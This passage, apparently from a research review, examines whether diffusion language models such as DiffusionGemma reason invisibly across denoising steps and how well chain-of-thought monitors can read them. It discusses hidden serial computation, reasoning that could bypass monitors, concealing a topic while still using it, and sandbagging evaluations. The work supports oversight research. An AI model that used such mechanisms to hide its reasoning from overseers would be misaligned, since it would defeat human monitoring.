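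With one token per position, the vectors amount to a second readable draft. This is stronger evidence for readability than the original ablation, but it comes from a slower model. The gentler sampler allows twice as many steps and accepts fewer tokens at each, so each step has less to pass on. The result does not show that DiffusionGemma could work without the fuller vectors in its usual 12 steps. Shen and colleagues found that withholding vectors from a waiting canvas slowed generation, which suggests that the vectors help save steps.

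### What the surviving tokens are

An ablation shows that a few tokens per position are enough, but those tokens could still have private meanings. Engels and colleagues therefore compared them with the finished text. DiffusionGemma answered 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, writing up to four canvases for each. It ran all 48 steps every time. The researchers assigned each surviving token to the first of these classes that fitted:

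- It is the final token at that position.
- It is a final token up to ten positions away.
- It is similar to the final token at that position, meaning that it is among the 50 nearest tokens in the vector space of another Gemma 4 model.
- It is similar to a final token nearby.
- It is none of these, so they counted it as uninterpretable.

With the 3% cut-off, over 85% of the tokens fell into the first four classes even at the earliest steps, so the model was mostly predicting the text it would eventually write. Keeping the top eight tokens gave less clear results, especially at late steps, when the model put nearly all the probability on one token at most positions and the other seven were arbitrary. Those seven are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues say they cannot rule out that such tokens carry hidden reasoning.

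The classes are so broad that a comma or a common word will often match something within ten positions by chance. A wrong digit probably counts as similar to the right one, so the method can class an intermediate result as a guess at the final text. The prompts were also ordinary conversation, whereas the ablations used hard benchmarks. The 85% figure is good evidence that the vectors contain familiar words related to the text, but weaker evidence that the model does no reasoning with them.

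### Counting squares between 400 and 800

One of the case studies asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. Since 20² is 400 and 29² is 841, the squares in between are those of 21 to 28, which makes eight. (Counting 400 itself would give nine.) An autoregressive model that answered immediately would have to produce the number in one forward pass. DiffusionGemma could leave the answer open while it worked on the text to its right:

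| Denoising step | Answer on the canvas | Rest of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | One digit and two digits about equally likely, with 12 the leading two-digit answer | Two copies of the same text, one shifted by a position |
| 4 | 9, with moderate confidence | Reasoning unfinished |
| 7 | 8, with high confidence | Reasoning finished, including the square roots of 400 and 800 |

The correction came only after the model had worked out the square roots, so a later part of the text appears to have changed an earlier part over several steps. This is serial computation within a canvas. The finished answer shows all the reasoning but not the order in which it arose. The 12 and the 9 are gone, and the text reads as though the model had the answer from the start.

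The two shifted copies at step 3 are an example of what Engels and colleagues call sequence smearing, in which the model holds more than one version of a passage at once. They compare it to beam search, a method that extends several candidate texts in parallel. The versions in their examples differed only in spacing, and Engels and colleagues found no convincing case of versions with different meanings.

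### When an early answer sticks

The model does not always correct 9 to 8. In other runs, it settled on an answer and the words around it before it had finished reasoning, and then failed to change them. Engels and colleagues call this lock-in. It was common when the right answer had a different number of tokens, because every later word then had to move, but it also happened when the number of tokens was the same.

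DiffusionGemma's sampler can replace accepted tokens, so it does not cause lock-in by itself. Lock-in probably occurs because the network treats an accepted token as evidence. The network changes the surrounding words to fit the 9, and at the next step those words raise the probability of 9. The falling temperature also sharpens the leading prediction. Engels and colleagues suggest that the model can correct itself only if it stays uncertain about the answer until the reasoning has settled.

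A low cap on steps makes this worse, even for a problem that fits easily on one canvas. If the run on square numbers had ended after step 4, the answer would probably have been 9.

The length of a short answer also settles early. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, DiffusionGemma was almost certain after the first step that everything past position 55 would be padding, and the answer came to 50 tokens. The researchers estimated the expected length at each step by adding up, over all positions, the probability that the position is not padding:

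expected length = (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₂₅₆)

where pᵢ is the probability of padding at position i. They varied the number of sentences in the request. The first estimate was already close to the final length, and the estimate two steps later predicted it almost perfectly. If the same happens on reasoning problems, the model decides how much room to leave for its reasoning before it has done much of it.

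### Recurrences, and a digit that disappears

DiffusionGemma often predicts which words it will use before it predicts where they will go. While writing a description of a function that checks brackets, it gave the word "bracket" some probability at many neighbouring positions until the wording of the sentence settled. Engels and colleagues found no such spread when the model continued a Collatz sequence, in which an even number is halved and an odd number is tripled and increased by one (7, 22, 11, 34, 17 and so on). The model could not predict more than one number ahead.

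If each step adds one number, the serial budget limits how far the model can continue the sequence. A 12-step run can add about 12 numbers, and adding 40 would take 40 steps, close to the cap. The observation is only a hint of this limit, because the researchers did not measure accuracy at different step counts.

The "Gold" task described earlier, in which the model writes "Gold" for any 3 in the units place, also uses a recurrence. If each number is the sum of the two before it, starting with 4 and 9, the sequence is 4, 9, 13, 22, 35, 57, and the correct output is 4, 9, 1Gold, 22, 35, 57. The 3 in 35 stays because it is in the tens place. To get from 9 to 22, the model has to add 13, a number it is not allowed to write in its answer.

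In successful runs, the 3 often stayed in the draft until the later numbers had stopped changing. In some runs, "Gold" rose to second or third place among the model's predictions but never to first, and the 3 stayed in the answer. This may be another effect of lock-in.

Engels and colleagues call the 3 causally necessary for the later numbers, but their evidence is the order of events. Replacing the 3 with another digit partway through a run would test the claim directly. The hidden step is also easy to recover here because the prompt defines "Gold". This case doesn't show how often DiffusionGemma overwrites intermediate results when the prompt does not ask for a substitution.

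### Cases where the model uses its vectors

In the "Gold" runs, the intermediate result was an ordinary digit on the canvas. The researchers who repeated the ablations looked for tasks in which the model calculates with less likely tokens, which only the vectors carry. In one task, DiffusionGemma had to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet, and it usually answered "G, J". Partway through a run, the researchers added some probability to H at the first position but kept G the most likely letter. One step later, the second letter changed from J to K, which is three places after H.

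The second position had responded to a candidate that was not the model's leading choice. When the researchers added several letters at once, the matching answers rose together more often than chance would explain. They think this works because moving three places along the alphabet is a simple rotation of the letters' internal vectors, so a blend of letters becomes the matching blend of answers. They found no significant effect for multiplication or absolute values.

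That experiment shows how the model reacts to interference. To test whether it also uses the vectors without interference, the researchers asked it for a palindrome made of words. For the first few steps, the canvas held a phrase about falling leaves that was not a palindrome. During those steps, a correct answer, "All for one and one for all", gained probability in the vectors, and it then replaced the first phrase on the canvas. When the researchers removed the correct answer's tokens from the vectors, the switch did not happen.

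DiffusionGemma can therefore hold two completions with different meanings and move from one to the other, which is close to what Engels and colleagues had looked for without success. A reader could have found the second phrase among the leading tokens in the vectors before it replaced the first on the canvas. The researchers found few such cases, and none in which the vectors held a calculation that people could not read.

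They also tested whether the model's answers depend on the reasoning in the same canvas. They replaced part of the written reasoning with random tokens, kept these in place at every step, and counted how often the answer changed. The answer changed more often on harder problems, where it also settled later in normal runs. On problems where the answer hardly depended on the reasoning, it settled before the reasoning did.

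In those easy cases, the model writes its reasoning after the answer, as a justification. An autoregressive model can also give an answer that doesn't depend on its reasoning, but it at least writes the reasoning first. We would expect the pattern on harder problems if a single pass is too shallow to solve them, but this is a correlation over a few families of problems, and hard problems differ from easy ones in other ways.

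### How often drafts change

Case studies cannot show how much revision takes place on ordinary tasks. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded which positions DiffusionGemma accepted at each step in 600 runs, 100 for each of six kinds of task. They measured the correlation between the order of acceptance and the order of the text, which is 1 for strict left-to-right writing and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

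| Task | Correlation with left-to-right order | Tokens accepted per step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.51 | 25.5 |
| Completing programs (HumanEval) | 0.43 | 23.0 |
| Writing programs (MBPP) | 0.60 | 19.8 |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 5.8 |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 12.6 |
| Structured data (JSON) | −0.04 | 8.5 |

The model tends to write from left to right, except when a fixed format determines where things go. On school mathematics it accepts about 25 tokens at a time, enough for a whole line of working. The drafts contain no information about the order in which the network worked out that line.

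A position sometimes lost its accepted status at a later step. Asaria and colleagues counted 4,524 such withdrawals, an average of 7.5 per run, but half the runs had two or fewer and 220 had none. Heavy use of accepted tokens as scratch space, as in the "Gold" runs, therefore seems unusual on these tasks. The count is a rough guide, because a withdrawn position may get the same token back, and a token may change while its position stays accepted.

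Faster settings may increase revision. A higher entropy limit lets DiffusionGemma accept more tokens per step, so it can finish in fewer steps, but in *RES* (2026) the model also revised accepted tokens more often when the limit was higher. In the same experiments, a growing share of the canvas had already settled as a run went on. The later steps mostly recalculate settled tokens, so the step count overstates how much of the serial depth the model uses.

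Earlier drafts can contain information that the current one lacks. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a decoding method that decides which tokens to accept based on how much each prediction has changed from step to step, which improved results on mathematics and code. An overseer might also learn more from a record of the drafts than from the latest draft.

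### Work that the next step never receives

In plain masked diffusion, predictions the model discards after each step can still affect the tokens it keeps, because masked positions can attend to one another's internal vectors during a pass.

In *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, He, Welleck and Fried (2026) tested whether attention between blank positions matters by training some small models normally and others without it. Without it, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to work out who owns what. In a related design, they could choose how many blanks took part, and accuracy rose as more did.

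The blanks therefore serve as working space within a pass. In Sudoku, the canvas shows the digit the model wrote in a cell, but not the provisional values of other cells that helped determine it. This extra work runs in parallel and does not lengthen the serial chain, because the number of layers stays the same. Autoregressive models can also have such working space. He and colleagues provided it by training them to predict several tokens ahead as well, and their results on the same puzzles improved greatly.

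Even when tokens pass from step to step, distant parts of a text may not depend on one another. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which LLaDA reconstructed encyclopaedia text and some filled positions were turned back into blanks partway through. This had the largest effect in the middle of a run, but it mostly affected the re-blanked positions themselves. On such text, many denoising steps probably make local repairs instead of continuing a long calculation. The steps might behave differently on a mathematical derivation.

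### Probing for correctness

If a model reasons across denoising steps, its internal state should contain more information about whether the answer will be right as the steps proceed. Chiu and Liu (2026) looked for this in LLaDA and Dream in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*. They ran each model for 128 steps, saved its internal vectors at seven points, and trained a simple classifier at each point to predict whether the finished output would be correct. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct output above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

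| Task | AUC after the first pass | Best AUC at later steps |
|---|---|---|
| JSON that fits a given structure | 0.78–0.80 | About 0.04 higher |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 |

The first column mostly reflects how hard the prompt is. A probe on Qwen2.5, the autoregressive model Dream is based on, did about as well on most of the tasks using only the prompt. The early signal also did not help choose among five attempts at the same JSON question, though it would have if it contained information about the particular attempt.

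The later gains are larger on tasks that need reasoning. But the canvas fills up during the run, so the vectors at late steps also contain the words the model has written, and the probe may be detecting a mistake that anyone could find in the text. Chiu and Liu checked simpler explanations, such as the length and format of the output, and the probe beat these in seven of eight comparisons. They did not compare it with a capable reader of the half-filled canvas. LLaDA and Dream discard their internal vectors after each pass, so any progress that carries over to the next step must be in the tokens.

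The accumulating signal is therefore equally consistent with reasoning across steps and with writing down a solution bit by bit. Chiu and Liu say they cannot attribute the gain to diffusion specifically rather than to repeated refinement in general.

### An internal measure of progress

LLaDA and Dream receive no input indicating how far denoising has advanced. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Clocks* that the networks compute this internally. A probe could use the vector at a single position, in any layer of LLaDA, to estimate what fraction of the output was already filled.

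They then tested whether the models use this information. They averaged the network's vectors over many texts for each stage of denoising, and during a run they replaced the average for the current stage with the average for another. Shifting a late layer's vectors towards a later stage made the model more confident, and shifting them towards an earlier stage made it less confident. Random changes of the same size had no consistent effect. Changes in early layers mostly faded before the output, so the network seems to re-estimate its progress across the layers.

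Unlike a probe, this intervention shows that the information affects the predictions. The information is harmless, since anyone can count the blanks on the canvas. But the network is tracking how full the canvas is, not how many steps remain, and a half-filled canvas looks the same in a 12-step run as in a 48-step run. Unless training teaches it otherwise, a plain masked model has no obvious way to notice that it has too few steps left and shorten its reasoning. Rulli and colleagues measured confidence, not accuracy, so their results do not show whether misjudging the stage causes mistakes.

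### Rewarding the whole denoising run

While all these studies examine models without training them further, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason through their denoising steps in *Reinforcing the Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought with Diffusion Language Models*. They borrow the term "lateral thinking" for reasoning that starts with scattered ideas and orders them later. Their method, DCoLT, requires only the final answer to be correct, so the drafts before it can be ungrammatical or incomplete.

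The model makes several attempts at each question. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. DCoLT compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question, then makes every choice in the better attempts more likely and every choice in the worse ones less likely. For LLaDA, the choices include which positions to fill and which tokens to put there. A small added module learns to rank the positions.

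| Benchmark | LLaDA | LLaDA after DCoLT |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.3% | 88.1% |
| MATH | 38.9% | 44.6% |
| HumanEval | 39.6% | 59.1% |
| MBPP | 40.2% | 51.6% |

Both versions used 256 steps for 256 positions, so filling several tokens at once cannot explain the difference. But reward training also improves autoregressive models, so part of the gain may be unrelated to the denoising order.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues froze LLaDA's weights and trained only the module that chooses which positions to fill. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 47% to 69% with the number of steps fixed at 64, so the gain came from the order. A better order may have let each pass build on more useful results, which would be a gain in serial computation. It may also have kept closely linked tokens out of the same step, since each of the 64 steps fills four positions at once. The experiment does not separate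 these two explanations.

Sudoku gives clearer evidence of step-by-step deduction. Huang and colleagues divided the empty cells in 4 × 4 puzzles into easy ones, which follow directly from the given numbers, and hard ones, which depend on other empty cells. A smaller diffusion model trained only on correct solutions filled both kinds at about the same time. After training with DCoLT, it filled the easy cells first. In one run, its early predictions for two hard cells were wrong but became correct as it filled the neighbouring cells. The DCoLT-trained model solved 96.2% of the puzzles.

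LLaDA never changes a filled token, so even after DCoLT training its finished text contains everything that passed between steps. In a model with self-conditioning, the same training could weaken Brown-Cohen and colleagues' argument for treating drafts as readable, because it rewards drafts for leading to the right answer, whether or not people can follow them. Huang and colleagues did not test how readable the drafts remained.

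### What DiffusionGemma inherits from Gemma 4

The ablations and most of the case studies concern one model, DiffusionGemma, which was converted from the autoregressive model Gemma 4. Gemma 4 had already learned to reason in ordinary written language, and the conversion was short. The researchers who repeated the ablations found signs of this inheritance inside the network. Probes they had trained on Gemma 4 to recognise 56 concepts mostly worked on DiffusionGemma too. Directions in Gemma 4's internal vectors that change the mood or topic of its text had similar effects in DiffusionGemma. But the two networks' vectors differed more and more in the later layers.

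Dream shows a similar inheritance from Qwen2.5. On the three tasks that need reasoning, Chiu and Liu found the strongest signs of correctness in about the same layers in both models. On the JSON task, these signs were strongest in much lower layers in Dream than in Qwen2.5, so diffusion training had changed some of the processing. In LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, the signs were concentrated in the upper layers, but LLaDA also differs from Dream in data and architecture.

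DiffusionGemma's vectors are readable partly because they are blends of token vectors and partly because the model started from Gemma 4. A model trained from scratch with the same design would also pass on such blends, but it might learn to use the tokens in ways that have little to do with their ordinary meanings. Starting from Gemma 4 makes this less likely, because the tokens had settled meanings before the model received any vectors as input.

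Engels and colleagues warn that long reinforcement learning could weaken that protection even in a converted model. Larger canvases would also leave room for more reasoning between finished pieces of text. Repeating the ablations on a model with the same design that was not converted from an autoregressive model would show how much of the readability comes from the architecture, and repeating them at several points during reinforcement learning would show whether the readability lasts.

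## Whether fewer steps push reasoning into visible text

An outside overseer will usually see only a diffusion model's finished text, not its drafts. If the necessity argument is right, cutting steps should help this overseer, because a model that can do less hidden calculation has to write more of its calculation down. Researchers could check this by varying the number of steps and measuring the written reasoning, but no such experiment seems to have been published. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4.

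### What the argument predicts

Suppose a task takes D dependent operations, one forward pass can do r of them, and the model runs N steps on each canvas. If the drafts carry results from step to step, one canvas covers r × N operations. The smallest number of canvases the task needs is then

K = D / (r × N), rounded up.

With two operations per pass, the numbers are:

| Dependent operations in the task | Canvases at 48 steps | Canvases at 12 steps | Canvases at 6 steps |
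|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 60 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 120 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The argument makes three predictions about what happens as the number of steps per canvas falls:

- Hard tasks gain more from written reasoning. At 48 steps, the 60-operation task fits on one canvas and further text is optional, but at 12 steps the model can't solve it without more text.
- Solutions spread over more canvases.
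- Suppressing the text does more harm. A model that may write only one canvas still solves the 60-operation task at 48 steps and fails at 12.

The 20-operation task looks the same at 48 and 12 steps. The argument applies only to tasks that exceed the hidden budget, so an experiment with easy questions could show no effect even if the argument is correct.

### Scores with and without thinking

To test whether written reasoning becomes more valuable, researchers would run one set of weights with and without thinking at several step caps. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* has scores for both modes but does not compare them across caps. It does allow a comparison between DiffusionGemma's two ways of decoding and Gemma 4. Each cell gives the score without thinking, then with it:

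| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, autoregressive | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.8 → 96.3 | 96.1 → 96.6 | 96.4 → 96.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 77.9 → 77.6 | 79.1 → 78.8 | 82.6 → 82.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 60.6 → 69.1 | 58.3 → 71.4 | 72.6 → 77.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 → 73.2 | 67.2 → 79.8 | 73.7 → 82.3 |
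| Putnam (university mathematics competition) | 57.1 → 67.4 | 59.7 → 74.7 | 72.9 → 81.0 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (varied reasoning) | 40.0 → 47.6 | 42.2 → 59.1 | 56.2 → 64.8 |
| AIME 2026 (school mathematics competition) | 50.8 → 69.1 | 57.5 → 84.2 | 80.0 → 88.3 |
| Average tokens per answer, seven benchmarks | 829 → 4,001 | 1,025 → 5,184 | 1,816 → 7,207 |

In diffusion mode, thinking adds 18 points on AIME and almost nothing on GSM8K or MMLU-Pro. We would expect this if hard problems need written reasoning. Gemma 4 also gains more from thinking on hard problems, so the pattern is not specific to models with few steps.

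Non-thinking mode does not remove written reasoning either. On AIME, DiffusionGemma's non-thinking answers average 1,309 tokens, or about five canvases, which leaves plenty of room for a worked solution. The table therefore compares short written solutions with long ones. (On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, thinking lowers the score from 66.0 to 54.3. The developers attribute this to a known fault: the model sometimes fails to mark the end of its thinking.)

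The extra text helps DiffusionGemma's two decoding modes by different amounts. Without thinking, they score within three points of each other on every test in the table except AIME, even though diffusion mode averages 68 passes per answer on the seven benchmarks, compared with 1,025 for autoregressive mode. With thinking, autoregressive mode leads by 7 to 15 points on GPQA Diamond, Putnam, BIG-Bench Extra Hard and AIME.

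Serial depth could explain why reasoning in visible text helps diffusion mode less than autoregressive mode. Another 256 tokens add 256 passes in autoregressive mode but only about 13 in diffusion mode, so extra text adds much less serial depth. But the smaller benefit could also have other causes, since diffusion mode produces less reasoning text and parallel sampling may introduce more mistakes into a long solution.

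The comparison can't test the prediction about steps, because autoregressive mode differs from diffusion in more than the number of steps. Its total chain is longer, but its hidden stretches between readable tokens are shorter. Those short stretches are also a reason to expect a large benefit from writing out reasoning.

When DiffusionGemma writes less because thinking is off, the number of denoising steps per canvas rises only slightly, from 12.6 to 14.1 on AIME and from 17.1 to 18.5 on Codeforces. Total passes per answer still fall from 391 to 91 on AIME and from 960 to 521 on Codeforces. The stopping rule may limit the increase in steps per canvas, since it ends a canvas once the predictions settle, even if they are wrong.

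### Whether the answers get longer

Researchers could test the prediction about length by lowering the step cap on a trained model and counting the canvases it generates. The count might change little, because DiffusionGemma, like LLaDA, gets no direct information about the cap. Its network receives the canvas, the self-conditioning vectors and the earlier text, but not the cap or the current step number.

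If a short run leaves an unfinished or wrong calculation on one canvas, the model could still continue or correct it on the next. To plan longer solutions from the start, it would probably have to train with few steps and earn higher rewards for writing more.

DiffusionGemma's answers became shorter as it trained with fewer and fewer steps. Engels and colleagues also found that its chain of thought had fewer characters than Gemma 4's on every monitorability evaluation they ran. The necessity argument would suggest the opposite, but these results do not refute it, because K is only a minimum. At 12 steps, a model that used to write 20 canvases for the 120-operation task could cut its text by three quarters and still write the five it needs.

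Developers can deliberately push a model towards that minimum by penalising long answers to save time and money, or by training the model to fold several written steps into one pass. Redwood Research points out that neither method changes its measure of depth, so a low depth does not guarantee that a model will still write out all the steps it used to write.

The reply is that such training can remove only text the model doesn't need, unless performance suffers. If developers trained the model to use fewer than five canvases on the 120-operation task, it would start to fail, and they could see this in its scores on hard problems. But they might accept the loss, as DiffusionGemma's developers did when they released the model despite its brevity.

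### Answers without written working

Researchers could measure how much suppressing written reasoning hurts performance by asking for an answer with no working at several caps on denoising steps. Nobody appears to have done this for DiffusionGemma, but a few individual cases show that denoising steps can partly replace written reasoning.

DiffusionGemma's developers asked it and Gemma 4 to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² with thinking switched off, giving the answer before the reasoning. The intermediate results are 121, 11, 8 and 56, and the answer is 56 − 81 = −25. Gemma 4 first answered −1, then worked through the calculation and corrected itself. DiffusionGemma's drafts also started with −1, but changed to −15 at the next denoising step and then settled on −25. The canvas was finished after five denoising steps. If the developers had stopped it after two, the answer would probably have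 been wrong.

DiffusionGemma sometimes solves the harder "Gold" task within one canvas, whereas Engels and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger autoregressive model, can't do it without chain of thought. A diffusion model with enough steps can therefore sometimes do without text that an autoregressive model needs. This supports the idea that fewer steps would make the text more necessary, but it doesn't show that a model given fewer steps would write more.

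A proper test would also need to check the intermediate drafts. Even when the prompt asks for only a number, DiffusionGemma works on 256 positions, so in principle it could write a derivation there and later replace it with padding. This may be rare, because the model usually settles the length of a short answer after the first step or two, but a test of the finished text alone would miss it.

### Growing ability within a single pass

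Researchers have started to measure how much autoregressive models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould et al., 2026) estimates time horizons without chain of thought. A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. According to Engels and colleagues, these horizons are longer in recent frontier models. They also cite work finding that such models increasingly combine several facts in one pass, as in naming the birthplace of a book's author.

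This growth reduces the model's need to write out its reasoning, because a higher r has the same effect in the formula above as a higher N. A model that does eight operations per pass covers 96 operations per canvas in 12 steps, the same as one that does two per pass in 48 steps. According to the necessity argument, the text should not change if developers cut steps to a quarter while the network's operations per pass quadruple.

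Deeper networks may explain little of the growth. Redwood Research cites a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If their ability without written reasoning has grown by more than that, they must be making better use of each layer. Step distillation can likewise help a diffusion model use each layer better.

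There is a limit to how far this can go. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Under widely held assumptions, no shallow circuit can solve this problem in general. Long plans are also among the things an overseer most wants to see written down. But as with the proofs described earlier, we can't tell from this result whether a particular plan fits within 12 steps.

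Engels and colleagues suggest running the no-reasoning time horizon test on DiffusionGemma and giving it problems that need long serial reasoning. Repeating both tests at several caps on denoising steps would provide a measurement of the hidden budget, which is currently assumed.

### What a monitor can infer from DiffusionGemma's text

An overseer cares more about how well a monitor works than how much text it has to read. Engels and colleagues therefore tested both models on a set of monitorability evaluations that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. A separate AI model acts as the monitor. It tries to infer something about the tested model's reasoning from the chain of thought and the answer, without seeing DiffusionGemma's drafts.

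In intervention tests, the researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, and check whether this changes the model's answer. The monitor then has to detect the influence of the prompt change in the text. Process tests use problems that can only be solved by one of a few known routes, such as applying a particular theorem, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model took one of them.

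The score, G-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of positives and clears 90% of negatives scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because it clears no negatives.

The two models got similar scores, but the comparison covers only six of the twelve datasets. Engels and colleagues dropped five of the nine intervention datasets because at least one model's behaviour barely changed when the prompt did. These included tests of whether the model agrees with users about their own conduct and whether it deliberately fails questions on dangerous knowledge. They dropped a sixth dataset, which removes the image from a question about a chart and tests whether the model pretends to have read the chart. DiffusionGemma never did, so there were no cases for the monitor to detect.

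Most of the remaining tests do not require much serial computation. Four of the six are intervention tests, in which a model can adopt a hint without a long calculation. Whether it mentions the hint depends on its habits, which DiffusionGemma could have inherited from Gemma 4. Only the two process datasets, on competition mathematics and graduate-level physics, directly test whether the text shows the reasoning a problem requires.

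DiffusionGemma's shorter reasoning complicates the comparison. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, so we would expect DiffusionGemma to score lower. Engels and colleagues could not match the lengths because neither model has a setting for reasoning length. The similar scores suggest that DiffusionGemma mostly leaves out text that would not have helped the monitor.

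Engels and colleagues also warn that the answers spanned many canvases, and that reasoning between canvases is autoregressive. In the speed tests described earlier, DiffusionGemma's answers averaged about 22 canvases on GPQA Diamond and 25 on AIME. At that length, its hidden calculation would pass through readable text every 12 to 15 steps, even if nobody could interpret the drafts. The result therefore gives little information about reasoning within one canvas, where diffusion differs most from token-by-token generation.

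Researchers have proposed evaluations in which DiffusionGemma reasons in fewer than 256 tokens. Running these at different step caps would also test the necessity argument. On problems that slightly exceed the budget of a short run, the model should either write out more of its reasoning or get more answers wrong as the step cap falls. Researchers have tested DiffusionGemma's monitorability only at its usual settings, so the similar scores are not evidence that cutting steps makes a model easier to monitor.

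Some evidence from autoregressive models, by contrast, suggests that depth matters. Redwood Research notes that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than that of OpenAI's earlier models. It thinks an architecture perhaps two or three times as deep could be part of the cause, but says the cause is unclear. DiffusionGemma may have eight to ten times Gemma 4's opaque depth in normal use, yet its scores were similar to Gemma 4's. Unless DiffusionGemma's drafts count as readable, opaque depth alone is a poor predictor of these scores.

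### Failing instead of writing more

A model with too few steps might simply give worse answers, as LLaDA and Dream did on BigGSM in Chen and colleagues' tests. *Thinking Diffusion* (2026) describes a similar experiment with LaViDa, a diffusion model that also reads images. With the output fixed at 64 tokens, its accuracy on visual reasoning questions fell consistently as the number of steps dropped, whichever rule was used to choose which tokens to keep. But the model had no room to write more, so the experiment could not have detected the response the necessity argument predicts.

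Chen and colleagues also tried prompts that tell a model how to reason. This is closer to the question, because it shows whether the models can benefit from working in explicit stages:

| Prompt | Dream, BigGSM | Dream, MATH-500 | LLaDA, BigGSM | LLaDA, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.2% | 37.0% | 48.0% | 34.8% |
| Think step by step | 41.2% | 34.0% | 35.6% | 32.4% |
| Make a plan, then follow it | 34.8% | 20.2% | 31.6% | 29.0% |
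| Solve easier sub-problems first | 35.3% | 16.2% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| Work on related questions in parallel | 47.2% | 43.6% | 55.7% | 38.2% |

Every prompt that asked for sequential reasoning either lowered the score or left it unchanged. Chen and colleagues report that such prompts also nearly doubled the number of decoding steps. Asking the models to reflect on their solutions did not help much either. The reflections had over 95% semantic similarity to the original reasoning, and about 10% of them led to errors.

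Written reasoning may still help diffusion models despite these results. LLaDA and Dream probably wrote worked solutions under the standard prompt too, so the table measures the effect of an added instruction, not of the written reasoning itself. Both models were also trained much less on long reasoning than DiffusionGemma.

DiffusionGemma's training shows how much that experience matters. Early in the first stage, which had a cap of 192 steps, the model scored lower in thinking mode than in non-thinking mode, so it did better when it wrote less. Its scores in thinking mode improved faster, however, and in the finished model thinking helps on nearly all hard problems.

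An overseer may not mind if a model fails when it cannot write enough, because a model that has to write down a long harmful plan to carry it out will either reveal the plan or fail. The developer has more reason to mind, because the same limit applies to useful work. It might respond by restoring the denoising steps, enlarging the canvas or adding layers. Any of these would also raise the hidden serial compute budget, unless people can read the intermediate drafts.

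### Text that leaves out the explanation

Even if having too few steps forces a model to write intermediate results into the text, the model need not explain them. In the 120-operation example, it could end each canvas with a single number and continue from there. A monitor could read all five canvases but might not be able to tell what the numbers mean or how the model got them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that opaque serial depth does not capture this problem.

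The order of the text in a finished program can mislead readers about the order in which the model wrote it. When Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma for a Python function, it first filled in the function's name and outer structure, then the main loop. It wrote the comments and the variables' starting values last, although they appear before the loop in the finished code. The researchers saw the same tendency in many other programs. A reader might think a comment above the loop was the plan for it, when the model wrote the comment afterward to fit the loop. The drafts record the order of writing, so a monitor with access to them could recover it.

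The best reply to these worries is that models so far seem to use words in their ordinary sense, and that in stress tests autoregressive models struggled to evade monitors on tasks they could do only by writing out their reasoning. Engels and colleagues find DiffusionGemma's chains of thought similar in quality to those of autoregressive models and think the chains are unlikely to conceal anything.

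Engels and colleagues are less sure how easily someone could change this. They suspect that DiffusionGemma may have much more control over the form of its text than ordinary reasoning models have over their chains of thought. A model with that control could follow an instruction not to mention a topic in its reasoning while still using that topic to reach the answer. They recommend running the tests of this ability that exist for autoregressive models on DiffusionGemma.
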